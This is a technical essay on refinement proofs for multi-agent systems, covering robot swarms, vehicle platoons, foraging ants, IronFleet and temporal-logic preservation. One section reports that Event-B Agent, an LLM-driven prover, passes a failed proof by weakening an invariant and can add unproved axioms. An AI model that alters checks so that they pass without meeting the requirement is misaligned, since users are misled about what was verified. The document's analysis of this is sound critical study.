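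Termination fails for another reason. System 2 stops only when *placed* equals *target*. System 3 also stops when *placed* is empty, because only a placed robot can recruit and only a recruiter's neighbourhood can be filled. Changing the guards to let unplaced robots recruit, or to let robots move without being recruited, would remove the deadlock but abandon the design. Li and Smith instead require at least one placed robot, the seed, at the start. No action removes anything from *placed*, so the condition holds from then on. Stoy's algorithm already had a seed, but with a new algorithm the designer might have discovered the need for one through the failed proof.

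The termination proof also needs the target to be in one piece. Otherwise the robots could stop after filling only the part that contains the seed. Li and Smith state this as the condition that *nb*\* links any two target positions, where *nb*\* means any number of steps from neighbour to neighbour. But *nb* covers all positions in space, so the path can leave the target, and a target in two separate pieces can satisfy the formula. The proof works if the path must stay inside the target, which is clearly what they intended.

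### Gradients, and room to move

In System 3, a recruited robot jumps to its place from anywhere. System 4 makes it travel in short steps. The new variable *grad* assigns numbers to some of the robots, and there are five actions:

- *CreateGrad* gives the number 0 to a placed robot next to an unfilled target position.
- *Propagate* lets a robot with number k give k + 1 to a neighbour that has no number or a larger one. If k is not 0, the robot must itself have a neighbour with number k − 1, which Li and Smith call its reference.
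- *Follow* moves an unplaced robot down the gradient. If it is next to a robot q, and q is next to a robot r with a smaller number, it moves to a vacant position that touches both q and r. It also loses its own number.
- *Join* moves an unplaced robot from one side of a recruiter to an unfilled target position on another side, where it becomes placed.
- *DissipateGrad* removes the 0 of a recruiter that has no unfilled target positions left around it, and the number of any other robot that has lost its reference.

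*Follow* and *Join* can occur only if the robots stay connected. The retrieve relation equates *target*, *placed* and *nb*, and requires every recruiter with an unfilled neighbouring position to have the number 0. It leaves out *atoms*, because the robots now spend most of their time on the way. *CreateGrad* corresponds to *Recruit* and *Join* to *Move*, while the other three actions stutter. (*Join* also needs the converse, that a robot with the number 0 and an unfilled neighbouring position is a recruiter. The printed relation lacks this, but a designer could add it without difficulty.)

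The termination check revealed a second design fault. A robot may be ready to follow the gradient but find every position around r occupied. If all remaining robots are blocked this way, System 4 stops before the shape is complete. Stoy avoided this by removing cubes from the desired shape until it was porous, like a scaffold. Li and Smith express this as two invariants. Every position in the target must have at least one neighbouring position outside the target, and the same must hold for the set of positions the robots currently occupy.

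The second invariant restricts the swarm's shape from the start, whereas Stoy's algorithm restricts only the final shape. A solid block of 27 robots, for example, violates the invariant because the robot in the middle has no vacant neighbour. In Object-Z, an action also cannot occur if it would break an invariant, so the condition blocks some moves that were possible before, and termination must be proved again.

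The invariant also does not guarantee Li and Smith's conclusion that *Follow* stays enabled until the shape is complete. It ensures that r has a vacant neighbour, but *Follow* requires a vacant position that touches both q and r, and the move must not disconnect any robot. The proof needs a stronger condition that takes the movement rules into account. In later work on self-reconfiguring robots, Thalamy, Piranda and Bourgeois designed the scaffold and the movement rules together so that the robots move through the scaffold deterministically.

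### How long can the robots stutter?

To prove convergence, Li and Smith bound the number of consecutive stuttering steps instead of giving a single variant. Let n be the number of robots, m the number of current recruiters, and dᵢ the distance from follower i to its nearest recruiter. The bounds for the three stuttering actions are:

- *Follow*: N_F = Σ(dᵢ − 1) + m(n − 1). Each follower needs at most dᵢ − 1 steps, because its final step is a *Join*. Cancelling a recruiter may send followers on a longer way round, which Li and Smith count as at most n − 1 extra steps for each recruiter.
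- *DissipateGrad*: N_D = n(n − 1). Each robot can be a recruiter once, and when it cancels its gradient, the others may have to drop theirs.
- *Propagate*: N_P = m(n − m) + N_F + N_D. Each follower may improve its number once per recruiter, and each *Follow* or *DissipateGrad* may make one further *Propagate* necessary.

For five robots, with one recruiter and four followers at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, N_F = (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) + 4 = 10, N_D = 5 × 4 = 20 and N_P = 4 + 10 + 20 = 34. At most 64 stuttering steps can occur before a robot joins the shape or starts recruiting. For a line of n robots with one recruiter at the end, the bound is (n − 1)(3n + 1), which is 29,799 for a hundred robots. Li and Smith assume the worst case throughout and don't claim that the bound is tight, but convergence only requires it to be finite.

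However, some arrangements of robots have no finite bound. A robot that has dropped its number can get a new one from a neighbour whose number is left over from the cancelled recruiter, but the argument assumes that it gets a new one at most once, and only from another recruiter.

Suppose six spare robots form a ring, and the recruiter touches only robot 1. Robot 1 has the number 1 and robot 2 the number 2. Another robot now joins the shape and fills the last position the recruiter had to fill, so the recruiter drops its 0. The run can continue like this:

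1. Robot 2 gives the number 3 to robot 3. Robot 1, which has lost its reference, drops its number.
2. Robot 3 gives the number 4 to robot 4. Robot 2 drops its number.
3. The numbers travel on around the ring. Robot 6 gives the number 7 to robot 1, robot 1 gives the number 8 to robot 2, and so on.

Every step satisfies its guard, because each robot passes on a number before the robot behind it drops its own. The numbers keep growing and no robot ever moves. Network engineers know a similar fault in routing protocols as the count-to-infinity problem. (A straight line contains no ring, so this doesn't refute the figure of 64 for five robots in a line.)

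The robot that has just joined could end the chase by creating its own gradient, since smaller numbers replace larger ones, but System 4 doesn't require it to. *Finitary Fairness in Action Systems* (2013) explains that such systems guarantee only minimal progress by default. Some enabled action must occur, but the same few may occur forever. A fairness condition would exclude the run if it required new recruiters to create their gradients eventually and every robot to pass on smaller numbers. Li and Smith's development has no such condition, so System 4 as it stands doesn't refine System 3.

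### Single robots and an unordered buffer

In System 4, *Follow* examines the numbers of two other robots and tests whether the whole swarm would stay connected. No single robot can do this. System 5 therefore gives each robot its own variables, which include:

- *grad*, its number, or ∞ if it has none
- *next*, the neighbours it knows to have smaller numbers
- *dependents*, the neighbours that may rely on it for their connection to the others
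- *joined*, which is true once it has settled in the shape
- *target*, a copy of the target shape, which is empty until the robot receives one

The robots communicate through an unordered buffer of triples, each containing a message, its sender and its receiver. MAZE provides the shorthands *send* and *receive* for adding and removing triples. These stand for ordinary Object-Z formulas, so the refinement rules apply unchanged. The retrieve relation recovers the variables of System 4 from the robots. For example, *atoms* is the set of all their positions, *placed* is the set of positions of robots for which *joined* is true, and *grad* is the collection of their finite numbers. All the variables of System 4 are now observable. The new stuttering actions are those that only handle messages or update a robot's stored information about its neighbours.

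A recruiter starts its gradient with *NewGrad*, which broadcasts the number 1. A robot that receives a number smaller than its own uses *SetGrad* to adopt the number, add the sender to *next*, and broadcast the number plus one. To move, robot *a* uses *Request* to ask a neighbour *b* in *next* for directions. Robot *b* uses *Respond* to name a neighbour *c* that is even closer to the recruiter. Robot *a* then uses *Move* to go to a vacant position next to both *b* and *c*.

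*SetGrad* should correspond to *Propagate*, and here action simulation fails. *Propagate* passes a number between neighbours, but a message can wait in the buffer while its sender moves away. The receiver would then adopt a number from a robot it no longer touches. For the proof to work, Li and Smith need the following invariant:

(grad(g), b, a) ∈ buffer ⇒ b is a neighbour of a

Robots can send only to their neighbours, so the invariant holds when b sends the message. To keep it true, b must stay until a has received the message. MAZE expresses this with a third shorthand, *progress*(s, r). As a guard, it blocks a robot's action while the buffer contains a message from that robot of a kind in s or a message to it of a kind in r. *Request* has this guard, so a robot cannot ask for directions while its neighbours still have to read its number or while an earlier request is open.

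A robot cannot look into the buffer, so an implementation would use a timer and wait for the longest time that delivery and a reply can take. *Progress* lets the designer leave this time out of the model. The proof therefore applies to real robots only if such a maximum exists and the timer runs at least that long.

The printed formulas don't quite achieve this. A robot with number k broadcasts k + 1, but the guard of *Request* requires its neighbours to have received messages with the number k. Li and Smith seem to have mixed two conventions, since the guard would be right if each message carried the sender's own number. The mixture also leaves two touching robots stuck if they have the same number k. A robot adds a neighbour to *dependents* when it receives a number larger than its own, so when the two robots send each other k + 1, each lists the other as a dependent. A robot with dependents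 may not request a move, and it removes a dependent only when that dependent moves.

The *progress* guard is also in the wrong place. After sending a request, a robot may receive a smaller number from somewhere else, adopt it and broadcast again. It can then move away as soon as the reply to its request arrives, while some of the new messages are still in the buffer. Putting the guard on *Move* as well would prevent this.

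Stoy proved that the robots stay connected if, among other conditions, a robot moves only when this would not change the numbers of its neighbours. He notes that the theorem fails if sources of the gradient can disappear. His settled robots therefore remain sources of the second gradient permanently. Li and Smith drop that gradient and cancel recruiters, so Stoy's theorem does not cover their version. They argue that a robot without dependents can leave safely, but this needs its own proof. Cancelling also leaves old entries in *dependents*, so two neighbours can again end up on each other's lists if a later gradient runs in the opposite direction.

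### A robot that is ready to move but blocked

The termination check at this level found another deadlock. A robot has received directions to c, but every position around c is occupied. It cannot move, and the unread reply in the buffer prevents it from making another request. Li and Smith add an action *CancelMove*, which is enabled when c has no vacant neighbouring position. It only removes the reply from the buffer.

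This makes a new loop possible. *Request* puts a request into the buffer, *Respond* replaces it with a reply, and *CancelMove* removes the reply. None of these actions changes a robot's own variables, so the whole system returns to the state it started in. If c is still surrounded, the robot can repeat these steps forever, getting the same reply each time. No variant can exist for this loop, for the same reason as when the two carts passed the token back and forth.

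Li and Smith's convergence argument doesn't exclude this loop. They note that a robot can have only one open request at a time, and that all other stuttering actions consume messages. They conclude that infinite stuttering is impossible if the buffer can contain only finitely many messages during a run. But this loop can go on forever even though the buffer never holds more than one of the robot's requests or replies. A bound on the total number of messages that robots send between two changes visible in System 4 would rule it out. Li and Smith argue for such a bound on gradient messages but not on requests.

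Do the other conditions in the development prevent the loop? The *progress* guard doesn't, because it is satisfied again after each *CancelMove*. The scaffold invariant on current positions would, since it guarantees that c always has a vacant neighbour. System 5, however, contains this invariant only for the target shape. The retrieve relation does require every state of System 5 to correspond to a state of System 4, where the invariant holds for the current positions too. There are then two possibilities:

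- The robots' moves preserve the invariant. *CancelMove* can then never occur, so the loop is impossible, but the action is useless.
- Some move breaks the invariant. The new state then corresponds to no state of System 4, so action simulation fails for that move, and *CancelMove* and the loop become possible.

Nothing in System 5, including the guard of *Move*, establishes the first case, and even in that case one deadlock remains. *Move* needs a vacant position next to both b and c, while *CancelMove* requires that c have no vacant neighbour. If c has vacant neighbours but none of them is next to b, neither action is enabled, and the robot waits with its reply unread. *CancelMove* should instead be enabled whenever no vacant position is next to both b and c. This would remove the deadlock but make the loop possible even when the scaffold invariant holds, so the designer would also have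 to limit the requests. For example, a blocked robot could wait until b or c reports a change around it.

In practice, the loop may do little harm. A robot that keeps asking wastes messages, but the others can carry on and may eventually make room. Stoy simulated his algorithm on two tasks, rearranging a flat rectangle into a disk and into a sphere. He ran the experiments twenty times with different numbers of robots, and every run reached the target shape. His simulator gave all robots a turn in every time step, in random order, so one robot's loop could not keep the others from acting. The experiments support Stoy's algorithm under that kind of scheduling. They don't test Li and Smith's version, which cancels gradients and uses a single gradient for two purposes, and they don't replace the missing convergence proof.

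### What the result depends on

Li and Smith wrote all these proofs by hand. They planned to translate MAZE into Event-B so that designers could use its proof tools, but none of the later papers that Smith lists on his page *Graeme Smith* has MAZE in its title. Tools would probably have caught most of the slips above. The endless chase around the ring needs only eight robots (the ring, the recruiter and the robot that joins), so a model checker might also have found it. A typical slip is in an appendix that Li and Smith wrote only for the reviewers. In System 4, *Join* moves a robot and makes it placed in one step. In System 5, the robot moves first and sets *joined* in a later action. The move alone doesn't match *Join* because, under the retrieve relation, the robot has arrived but is not placed. Counting robots with a non-empty copy of the target as placed would fix this, because a robot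 stores that copy in the same step as it moves.

The hand proofs showed that the swarm needs a seed, robots need room to move, senders must stay within reach, and blocked robots need a way out. Each missing requirement was a fault in the design rather than the notation, and each time the failed formula showed which states caused the problem. The development doesn't prove that the swarm always completes its shape.

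Even with all the repairs, the result would hold only for robots that fit the model. The model assumes that messages never get lost, because allowing for loss would, according to Li and Smith, greatly complicate the simple protocols. *Progress* in particular depends on this assumption, since a lost message is no longer in the buffer and would look the same as one that the neighbour has received. The model also assumes that robots never fail. It has exactly as many robots as target positions, so a single broken robot would leave a gap. Stoy, by contrast, mentions as an advantage of such robots that spare modules can replace broken ones.

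The model also contains no probabilities and no explicit time. A completed proof would show that the robots eventually finish, but not how long they take. In Stoy's simulations, the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

The geometry is another restriction. *Follow* needs two robots, q and r, and a vacant position that all touch one another. Stoy's cubes touch only at their six faces, so no three positions on their grid are mutual neighbours and *Follow* could never occur. Li and Smith leave the shape of space open, so the development can still apply to other arrangements, such as cells in a honeycomb pattern.

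Finally, a robot in System 5 chooses a vacant position and occupies it in a single step. Two real robots could both sense the same vacancy before either moves into it, which is the look-then-drive fault from the bridge again. Stoy's simulator also avoids this by letting only one robot move at a time, and he points out that a system whose robots move in parallel has to address it. Solving it in MAZE would take a further refinement step, in which robots reserve a position before they enter it.

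## On which other agent systems has refinement been used, and at what cost?

Li and Smith proved the swarm's refinement steps by hand. Most other refinements of agent systems use Event-B and its standard tool, Rodin. Rodin generates the proof obligations and proves as many as it can, and the user proves the rest.

These developments differ in what they prove about the system's goal. The strongest result is that every run reaches the goal. A weaker one is that the goal always stays reachable, although the system may never reach it. On the bridge, for example, cart B can always cross later, but it never does if A keeps crossing. Some developments have no goal and prove only that nothing bad happens.

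### A convoy of vehicles

Lanoix (2008), in *Event-B Specification of a Situated Multi-Agent System*, models a platoon, a convoy in which each vehicle follows the one in front. The system-level property is the invariant that the distance between neighbouring vehicles always exceeds a critical distance.

In the abstract model, all vehicles jump at the same time to new positions that satisfy the invariant. Four refinements add the details:

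1. The vehicles move one after another, starting with the leader.
2. Each movement follows from the vehicle's speed and an arbitrary acceleration.
3. Each vehicle chooses its acceleration before any of them moves.
4. Each vehicle first reads its sensors and then calculates the acceleration from the readings.

A real vehicle perceives, decides and then moves, but the development introduces these stages in reverse order. This lets the designer state the safety property first and work out later how a controller could satisfy it.

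One of the 213 proof obligations remained unproved. It concerns emergency braking, and requires that a vehicle closer than a set alert distance preserve the critical distance when it brakes as hard as it can. Lanoix suspected a mistake in the model. The likely reason is that the invariant restricts distances but not speeds, so a vehicle can be 10 metres behind another while travelling at 20 metres per step. If full braking reduces the speed by 4 metres per step, the vehicle still covers 18 metres in the next step. The obligation compares the vehicle's new position with the current position of the vehicle in front, so it fails. The model needs a further invariant to ensure that every vehicle has enough room to brake.

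Rodin also failed to prove that the distance a vehicle perceives is never negative, so Lanoix changed the variable's type to allow negative values. The proof failed because an invariant was missing. From the first refinement on, the no-collision condition covers only vehicles that have already moved in the current round, so it covers none while the vehicles read their sensors. Adding an invariant that each round starts from the positions in which the previous one ended would have been a better repair.

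The development specifies no goal for the convoy, and a convoy that never moves satisfies the invariant. Lanoix left two other desirable properties for later work, namely that the convoy stays together and that speed changes don't travel down it in waves.

### Robots that clean a territory

*Development of Fault Tolerant MAS with Cooperative Error Recovery by Refinement* (Pereverzeva, Troubitsyna and Laibinis, 2012) starts from the goal of having robots clean a whole territory, which consists of zones and sectors. Base stations assign sectors to the robots, and both robots and stations can fail. The abstract model has a single variable, which records whether the territory is clean. Two refinements divide the goal into goals for each zone and then each sector, and four more introduce the agents, their messages, robot failures and station failures.

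Each station has a map of the territory, which may be out of date. An invariant ensures that no station marks a dirty sector as clean. A station can mark a clean sector as dirty while a message is on its way, but this can't cause the system to miss a sector.

The argument that the robots reach the goal uses a variant, the number of dirty sectors plus the number of robots attached to a station. Cleaning a sector reduces the first number. If a robot fails, its station detaches it, which reduces the second. Attempts to clean therefore cannot go on forever. Pereverzeva and colleagues also assume that messages always arrive and that the last working robot and the last working station never fail.

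However, the variant doesn't show that the robots keep making attempts. A station can send idle robots to another station that has failed robots, so if two stations each still have a failed robot attached, the guard as printed lets them send the same idle robot back and forth forever. During these transfers, the variant never changes and no cleaning gets done. The two carts that kept passing the token had the same problem. The goal stays reachable, but proving that every run reaches it requires a fairness condition or a limit on these transfers.

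### Ants that collect food

In *A Stepwise Refinement based Development of Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems*, Graja, Migeon and colleagues (2016) model an ant colony that should bring all the food to its nest. An ant follows the smell of food if there is any. Otherwise, it follows the scent that other ants leave on their way home from food. If it smells neither, it wanders at random.

The abstract model requires only that each ant perceive, decide and act in turn, and does not include the goal. Three refinements add the possible actions, the decisions and the perceptions. A failed proof obligation showed that an ant could walk into an obstacle. Strengthening the guard prevented this but left the ant stuck, so the model also needed an action for when its path is blocked.

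Because of this bottom-up order, refinement doesn't carry the goal down to the individual ants, as it was meant to do for the swarm, so the goal needs a separate proof on the finished model. An earlier paper by Graja, Migeon and colleagues, *A Pattern based Modelling for Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems with Event-B*, left this problem open because agents that change their plans in response to one another don't always make steady progress. The 2016 paper uses seven variants, one for each kind of action. The variant for harvesting is the amount of food outside the nest, and the variant for returning ants is their total distance from the nest.

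Random wandering is harder because an ant may walk away from the food. Graja and colleagues assume strong fairness for the random move that lets an ant follow a scent again, which means that the move must eventually occur if it is enabled infinitely often. The proof rule also requires that the move eventually become enabled, a premise they state without deriving. An ant that walks back and forth between two empty locations never comes near a scent, so the move is never enabled and the run still satisfies the fairness assumption. Strong fairness for each individual move between neighbouring locations would rule this out, at least on a finite map where ants can reach every location from any other.

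The variants also have to be combined. The variant for dropping food is the set of ants about to drop it, but this set grows again whenever another ant arrives with a load. The cycle ends only because the food outside the nest runs out.

All this assumes that nobody adds food or obstacles in the meantime. A second property is that the ants should eventually detect new food. However, its formal version applies only if a searching ant has already chosen the food's location as its next step, and the model defines detection as this choice. Proving the property therefore shows almost nothing about whether the ants will find the food.

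### Doctors, negotiators and agents with beliefs

*Formal Development of Resilient Distributed Systems* (Pereverzeva, 2015) includes a hospital system developed with Troubitsyna and Laibinis. Software agents represent doctors and patients, and a central service tracks who is connected and passes on calls. The main results are safety properties, for example that a doctor visiting a patient always has the latest version of the patient's record. The last refinement divides the system into modules for doctors, patients and the central service.

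Pereverzeva also requires that a doctor eventually answer every critical request, such as an emergency call. The proposed proof shows that the action of accepting a request converges. But an action that never occurs also converges, so this proof would succeed even for a hospital where no doctor ever answers. Proving the requirement means showing that the action eventually occurs, which depends on doctors being available and on fairness.

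In *Incremental Development of Multi-Agent Systems in Object-Z*, Smith and Winter use refinement to add negotiation. Agents on a grid walk towards their own tasks. An agent that comes across a cooperative task can coordinate it and recruit others. The abstract specification leaves this choice open. The first refinement adds rewards, so that an agent coordinates a task only if it expects to earn at least as much per unit of time as it would from its own task. The second refinement adds the negotiations.

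Strengthening the guard in this way doesn't block an agent, because the agent can always stay with its own task. But the specification allows it to keep making that choice forever while nobody moves. The specification also lets a coordinator complete a cooperative task alone, because it only requires everyone involved to be present. The refinement therefore preserves the rules of cooperation but doesn't guarantee that agents will cooperate.

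Lăcrămioara Aştefănoaei and Frank de Boer apply refinement to agents programmed with beliefs about the world and goals that they pursue through plans. In their abstract language, BUnity, an agent has a set of beliefs and may perform any action whose guard follows from them. In their concrete language, BUpL, an agent follows plans and has rules for what to do if an action fails. They prove by simulation that a BUpL agent refines a BUnity agent. For a cart on the bridge, the abstract program might allow the cart to enter if it believes that it holds the token, and the concrete one might add a plan for approaching the bridge and another for trying again after a failure.

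Li and Smith object that this approach allows only a single refinement step, from one language to the other. A designer can't start with the function of the whole system and gradually add the interactions between agents, a process that took five specifications for the swarm. The approach does suit the end of development, when the designer already knows what each agent should do. But a guard on beliefs is safe only if the beliefs are accurate enough, so the token example would still need its invariant.

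### How much proof is needed?

Three of the Event-B developments come with counts of their proof obligations:

| System | Refinement steps | Obligations | Proved automatically | Result about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon (Lanoix) | 4 | 213 | 83% | none, safety only |
| Cleaning robots (Pereverzeva and colleagues) | 6 | over 230 | about 80% | stays reachable; reached with added fairness |
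| Foraging ants (Graja and colleagues) | 3, before the goal is introduced | 156 | about 66% | reached if the fairness argument is completed |

The automatic share varied widely between steps, which the averages don't show. For the ants, it was 85% and 79% in the first two refinements but only 40% in the third, which introduced smells. For the platoon, it fell to 63% when the model began using division to calculate positions, then rose to about 90%. The difficulty of a step depends more on its mathematics than on how late it comes in the development. The ants' figure also excludes the proof about the colony's goal, which probably required most of the thinking but for which Graja and colleagues give no count.

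These projects produced models. Proving running software correct takes much more work. The historical reference point is IronFleet, which Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in 2015. They built two distributed systems: a library that keeps copies of a service consistent on several machines, and a store that divides its data among machines. For each, they proved that the code refines a distributed protocol and that the protocol refines a short specification of the whole system. They proved liveness as well as safety, given assumptions about the machines and the network.

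IronFleet took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method. It has roughly 5,000 lines of executable code and 39,000 lines of proof. Part of the work was to justify treating several operations of one machine as a single step even though other machines run at the same time. The Event-B models above mostly assume that steps are indivisible.

### Models and proofs written by a language model

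*Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn requirements in ordinary language into a chain of Event-B models with their proofs. The model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at its medium reasoning setting. Current models would probably do better.

The system works in three stages:

1. The language model plans the refinement steps. It decides which requirements to introduce at each step and proposes the retrieve relations.
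2. It writes the model for the next step in a fixed format. A compiler checks the result and returns any errors for correction.
3. A model checker searches for states that violate an invariant, and automatic provers then attempt the obligations. If a proof fails, the language model can change the model, the proof or both.

A set of repair rules helps in the last stage. For example, if the obligation is to prove that an expression such as f(x) is defined, the suggested repair is to strengthen a guard or change the invariant. After every change to the model, the system reruns all earlier proofs.

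Wang and colleagues tested the system on 27 developments, which include classic examples collected by Abrial and some real-world systems. They sorted them by the number of requirements, with nine in each group:

| Group | Average number of obligations | All obligations proved | Refinement obligations proved | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 89 | 99.5% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Medium | 174 | 97.0% | 95.6% | 93.5% |
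| Complex | 284 | 97.1% | 82.1% | 93.7% |

An average run took 74 minutes and 1.7 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Event-B Agent fulfilled 93.8% of the requirements overall. Wang and colleagues compared it with an adapted version of PAT-Agent, a 2025 system by a team that included some of the same researchers. PAT-Agent uses model checking without proofs, and the adapted version fulfilled 75.8%. GPT-5 with automatic provers but no repair fulfilled 69.0%.

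Refinement itself helped with the complex examples. When Wang and colleagues removed it but kept the repair rules, the share of fulfilled requirements in that group fell from 93.7% to 75.5%. In the simple group it rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.8%, so small systems apparently don't benefit from intermediate models.

These rates are impressive for an automatic system, but proving 97% of the obligations doesn't verify a system. On average, about four obligations per system remained open, and the platoon case shows that a single open obligation can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues define a model as correct only if it covers every requirement and every obligation is proved. Their results are averages, so they don't show how many of the 27 models met this standard.

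The 82.1% in the complex group is the most serious weakness, because these obligations connect one model to the next. In the last column, a requirement proved in an abstract model counts as fulfilled in all later models, which is justified only if the refinement between them is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and treat the figure as an approximation. Abrial's examples also appeared in his 2010 book, so GPT-5's training data may have included some of the solutions.

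### Who checks the specification?

The provers check that the formulas follow from one another but can't check that they state what the user wanted. In Event-B Agent, the language model writes the invariants and also labels them with the requirements they represent, and the evaluation uses these labels to count fulfilled requirements. Wang and colleagues corrected labels by hand when the format was wrong, but this correction doesn't check what the invariants mean.

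One of their own examples shows the difficulty. The task is to search a list of values f for the smallest one. The requirement is that, at the end, the index j lies in the domain of f and f(j) is the minimum. The system first wrote the invariant

has_j = TRUE ⇒ f(j) = min(ran(f))

where *has_j* records that the search has found its answer. The provers could not show that f(j) is defined, because j might lie outside the domain. The system then changed the invariant to

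has_j = TRUE ∧ j ∈ dom(f) ⇒ f(j) = min(ran(f))

The proof now succeeds. But although the repair function has the name *StrengthenInvariant*, the new invariant is weaker, because it allows the search to end with an index outside the domain. The requirement belongs on the other side of the arrow:

has_j = TRUE ⇒ j ∈ dom(f) ∧ f(j) = min(ran(f))

The algorithm in this example returns a valid index, so the mistake causes no harm. But an algorithm that doesn't return a valid index would also satisfy the invariant.

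The system may also add axioms, which need no proof. When a proof needs x = y but only f(x) = f(y) is known, one repair rule suggests adding an axiom that f(x) = f(y) implies x = y. If f assigns robots to their home stations, this axiom means that no two robots share a station. That may be false of the user's real system, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it. If another axiom states that two robots do share a station, the axioms contradict each other, and every obligation becomes provable. The model checker looks for such contradictions, but it can't detect an axiom that is consistent with the others and false of the real system.

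Someone who knows the intended system therefore has to read the formal requirements, the axioms and the assumptions about the environment. If the refinement proof is complete, this is much less work than reading the whole development, because the proof obligations cover the intermediate models. IronFleet's specifications are short enough to read in full. A reader can also test an invariant by deliberately introducing a fault. For example, if the search algorithm above returned an index outside the domain, the repaired invariant would still hold, which would show that it doesn't express the requirement.

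## Which system-level properties survive refinement?

Suppose a designer has proved that every trace of the abstract system A belongs to some set P. If C refines A, then

tr(C) ⊆ tr(A) ⊆ P

so every trace of C belongs to P as well, and nobody has to prove the property again. This covers every property that a single run either has or lacks. It doesn't cover requirements that compare several runs, such as keeping a secret, or requirements about what an agent knows or can enforce. These survive only under stronger forms of refinement, and some of them depend on what the nondeterminism in the specification was supposed to mean.

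### Safety and liveness

The one-line argument also works for liveness if traces are complete runs, as in Li and Smith's definition. A proof that omits the termination and convergence obligations covers only the finite beginnings of runs. This is enough for safety, because any safety violation occurs within finitely many steps, but not for liveness, as the example of the two parked carts showed.

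Even a safety property can fail to survive refinement if it mentions details that the abstract system doesn't have. Schneider and colleagues give the example "the lift doors never close", which is true of an abstract lift without doors and false once a refinement adds them. "Every action is an *enter* or a *leave*" also holds for the bridge specification but not for the token design. To survive, the property has to be about the observable traces, which leave out the stuttering steps.

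### Temporal logic in Event-B

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of single runs. G φ means that φ holds from now on, F φ that it holds now or later, and X φ that it holds after the next step. For example, G(top ⇒ F ground) means that whenever a lift goes to the top, it later returns to the ground floor. If a refinement adds doors, the lift can violate this formula by getting stuck with them open or by opening and closing them forever.

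Hoang, Schneider and colleagues (2016), in *Foundations for using Linear Temporal Logic in Event-B refinement*, worked out which formulas survive a chain of Event-B refinements. A formula first needs a translation, because new actions now occur between the old ones. "The next action is *enter(A)*" becomes "new actions occur until *enter(A)* does", where "until" requires that *enter(A)* really does occur. X φ now means that φ holds after the next action that implements an abstract one. If every refinement step satisfies its obligations, the translated formula holds for the last machine in the chain under these conditions:

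| Formula | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Events and state conditions, combined with G, F, X, "until", "and", "or" | The last machine never deadlocks and has no anticipated events left |
| The same with negation | Also, each concrete state represents at most one abstract state |
| Formulas that say an event is enabled | Also, whenever that event is enabled in the abstract machine, a concrete version of it or some new event is enabled in the last machine |

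Machines in the middle of the chain may get stuck or loop, as long as a later refinement removes the fault. However, the theorem doesn't apply to a system that is meant to stop, such as the swarm.

The swarm shows why negation needs an extra condition. System 2's retrieve relation does not fix the robots' positions in System 1 until the shape is complete, so a single state of System 2 can represent some states of System 1 in which a certain position is occupied and others in which it is empty. A translated state condition is true if at least one of the represented states satisfies it. The translation of "the position is occupied" is therefore true in that state of System 2, and the negation of the translation is false, even if the position is empty in the matching run of System 1.

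Implications also contain a negation, since "if p then q" means "not p, or q", so most useful requirements about states need this condition. Hoang and colleagues apply their result for formulas without negation to some implications about a vending machine. This causes no error, because each concrete state in that example represents only one abstract state.

Refinement can fail to preserve enabledness, as the bridge example shows. In the specification, B can enter whenever the bridge is empty. In the one-pass design, the bridge may be empty while A holds the token and no pass is left. B can't enter in this state, and no new action is available either, so the property doesn't survive. The design still satisfies the termination obligation because A can enter.

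The theorem is useful because a model checker can verify a property on a small machine and the result also holds for a large one. In Hoang and colleagues' vending machine example, the abstract machine has three states and the final one has infinitely many. They checked on the abstract machine that whenever a customer selects an item, the machine later dispenses one.

This doesn't guarantee that a customer who selects chocolate gets chocolate, because the machine may keep selling biscuits forever. Weak fairness would exclude such a run, because it requires any event that stays enabled from some point on to occur infinitely often. The formula "if the machine is weakly fair, it dispenses chocolate infinitely often" holds early in the chain and survives in translated form, but someone still has to ensure that the finished machine is fair.

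### Giving every agent its turn

In *The Unit-B Method*, Hudon, Hoang and Ostroff (2015) make fairness part of the model. They start with a mutual exclusion problem that is essentially the bridge with any number of carts, where each cart is idle, waiting or on the bridge. An Event-B proof can use the variant 2c + i, where c is the number of carts on the bridge and i the number of idle carts. The variant falls by one when a cart starts waiting, because i falls by one, and when a cart leaves the bridge, because c falls by one and i rises by one. These steps therefore can't continue forever without some cart entering. Together with deadlock freedom, this proves that carts keep entering the bridge, but a particular cart may still wait forever.

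For each agent, Unit-B attaches two conditions to an event, a coarse schedule and a fine schedule. If the coarse schedule stays true and the fine schedule becomes true infinitely often, the event must eventually occur. For *enter(B)*, the coarse schedule is "B is waiting" and the fine schedule is "the bridge is empty". If every cart on the bridge must eventually leave, the bridge becomes empty again and again, so B eventually crosses.

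A refinement has to preserve these schedules, which leads to proof obligations that Event-B doesn't have. Let c and f be the abstract coarse and fine schedules, and let c′ and f′ be the concrete ones. In the basic case, where the event keeps its agents, the designer proves that:

- whenever c and f hold, c′ holds then or later
- once c′ holds, it remains true until c becomes false
- whenever c and f hold, f′ holds then or later
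- c′ and f′ together imply f.

For *enter(B)* in the token design, we keep the coarse schedule and let f′ be "B holds the token and is off the bridge". The two conditions on c′ are immediate, and the last condition follows from the invariant that a cart on the bridge holds the token. The condition on f′ requires that whenever B is waiting and the bridge is empty, B eventually gets the token. A design in which A never passes the token violates this condition but meets all the others.

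The designer can repair it by adding a fine schedule for *pass(A)*. The schedule must be fine because A's crossings keep interrupting the condition under which A can pass. A must also not stop permanently while it holds the token and can't pass it on.

Hudon and colleagues cite a survey in which liveness properties make up 45% of system properties, so a method that preserves only safety properties leaves out a large share of what users ask for.

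### Secrets and sets of runs

Suppose a device stores a secret bit and outputs one bit. Its specification allows either output whatever the secret is, so there are four possible runs. Someone who sees only the output learns nothing about the secret, because either output can occur with either secret. A designer implements the device by copying the secret bit to the output. Two runs remain, one where both bits are 0 and one where both are 1. This is a correct refinement because the specification allows both runs, but the output now always reveals the secret.

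Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements of this kind in 2008. A trace property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system has a hyperproperty if its complete set of traces is one of these sets. Secrecy here requires that, for every run and every possible value of the secret, some run with that value produces the same output. The set of four runs satisfies this, but the set of two doesn't.

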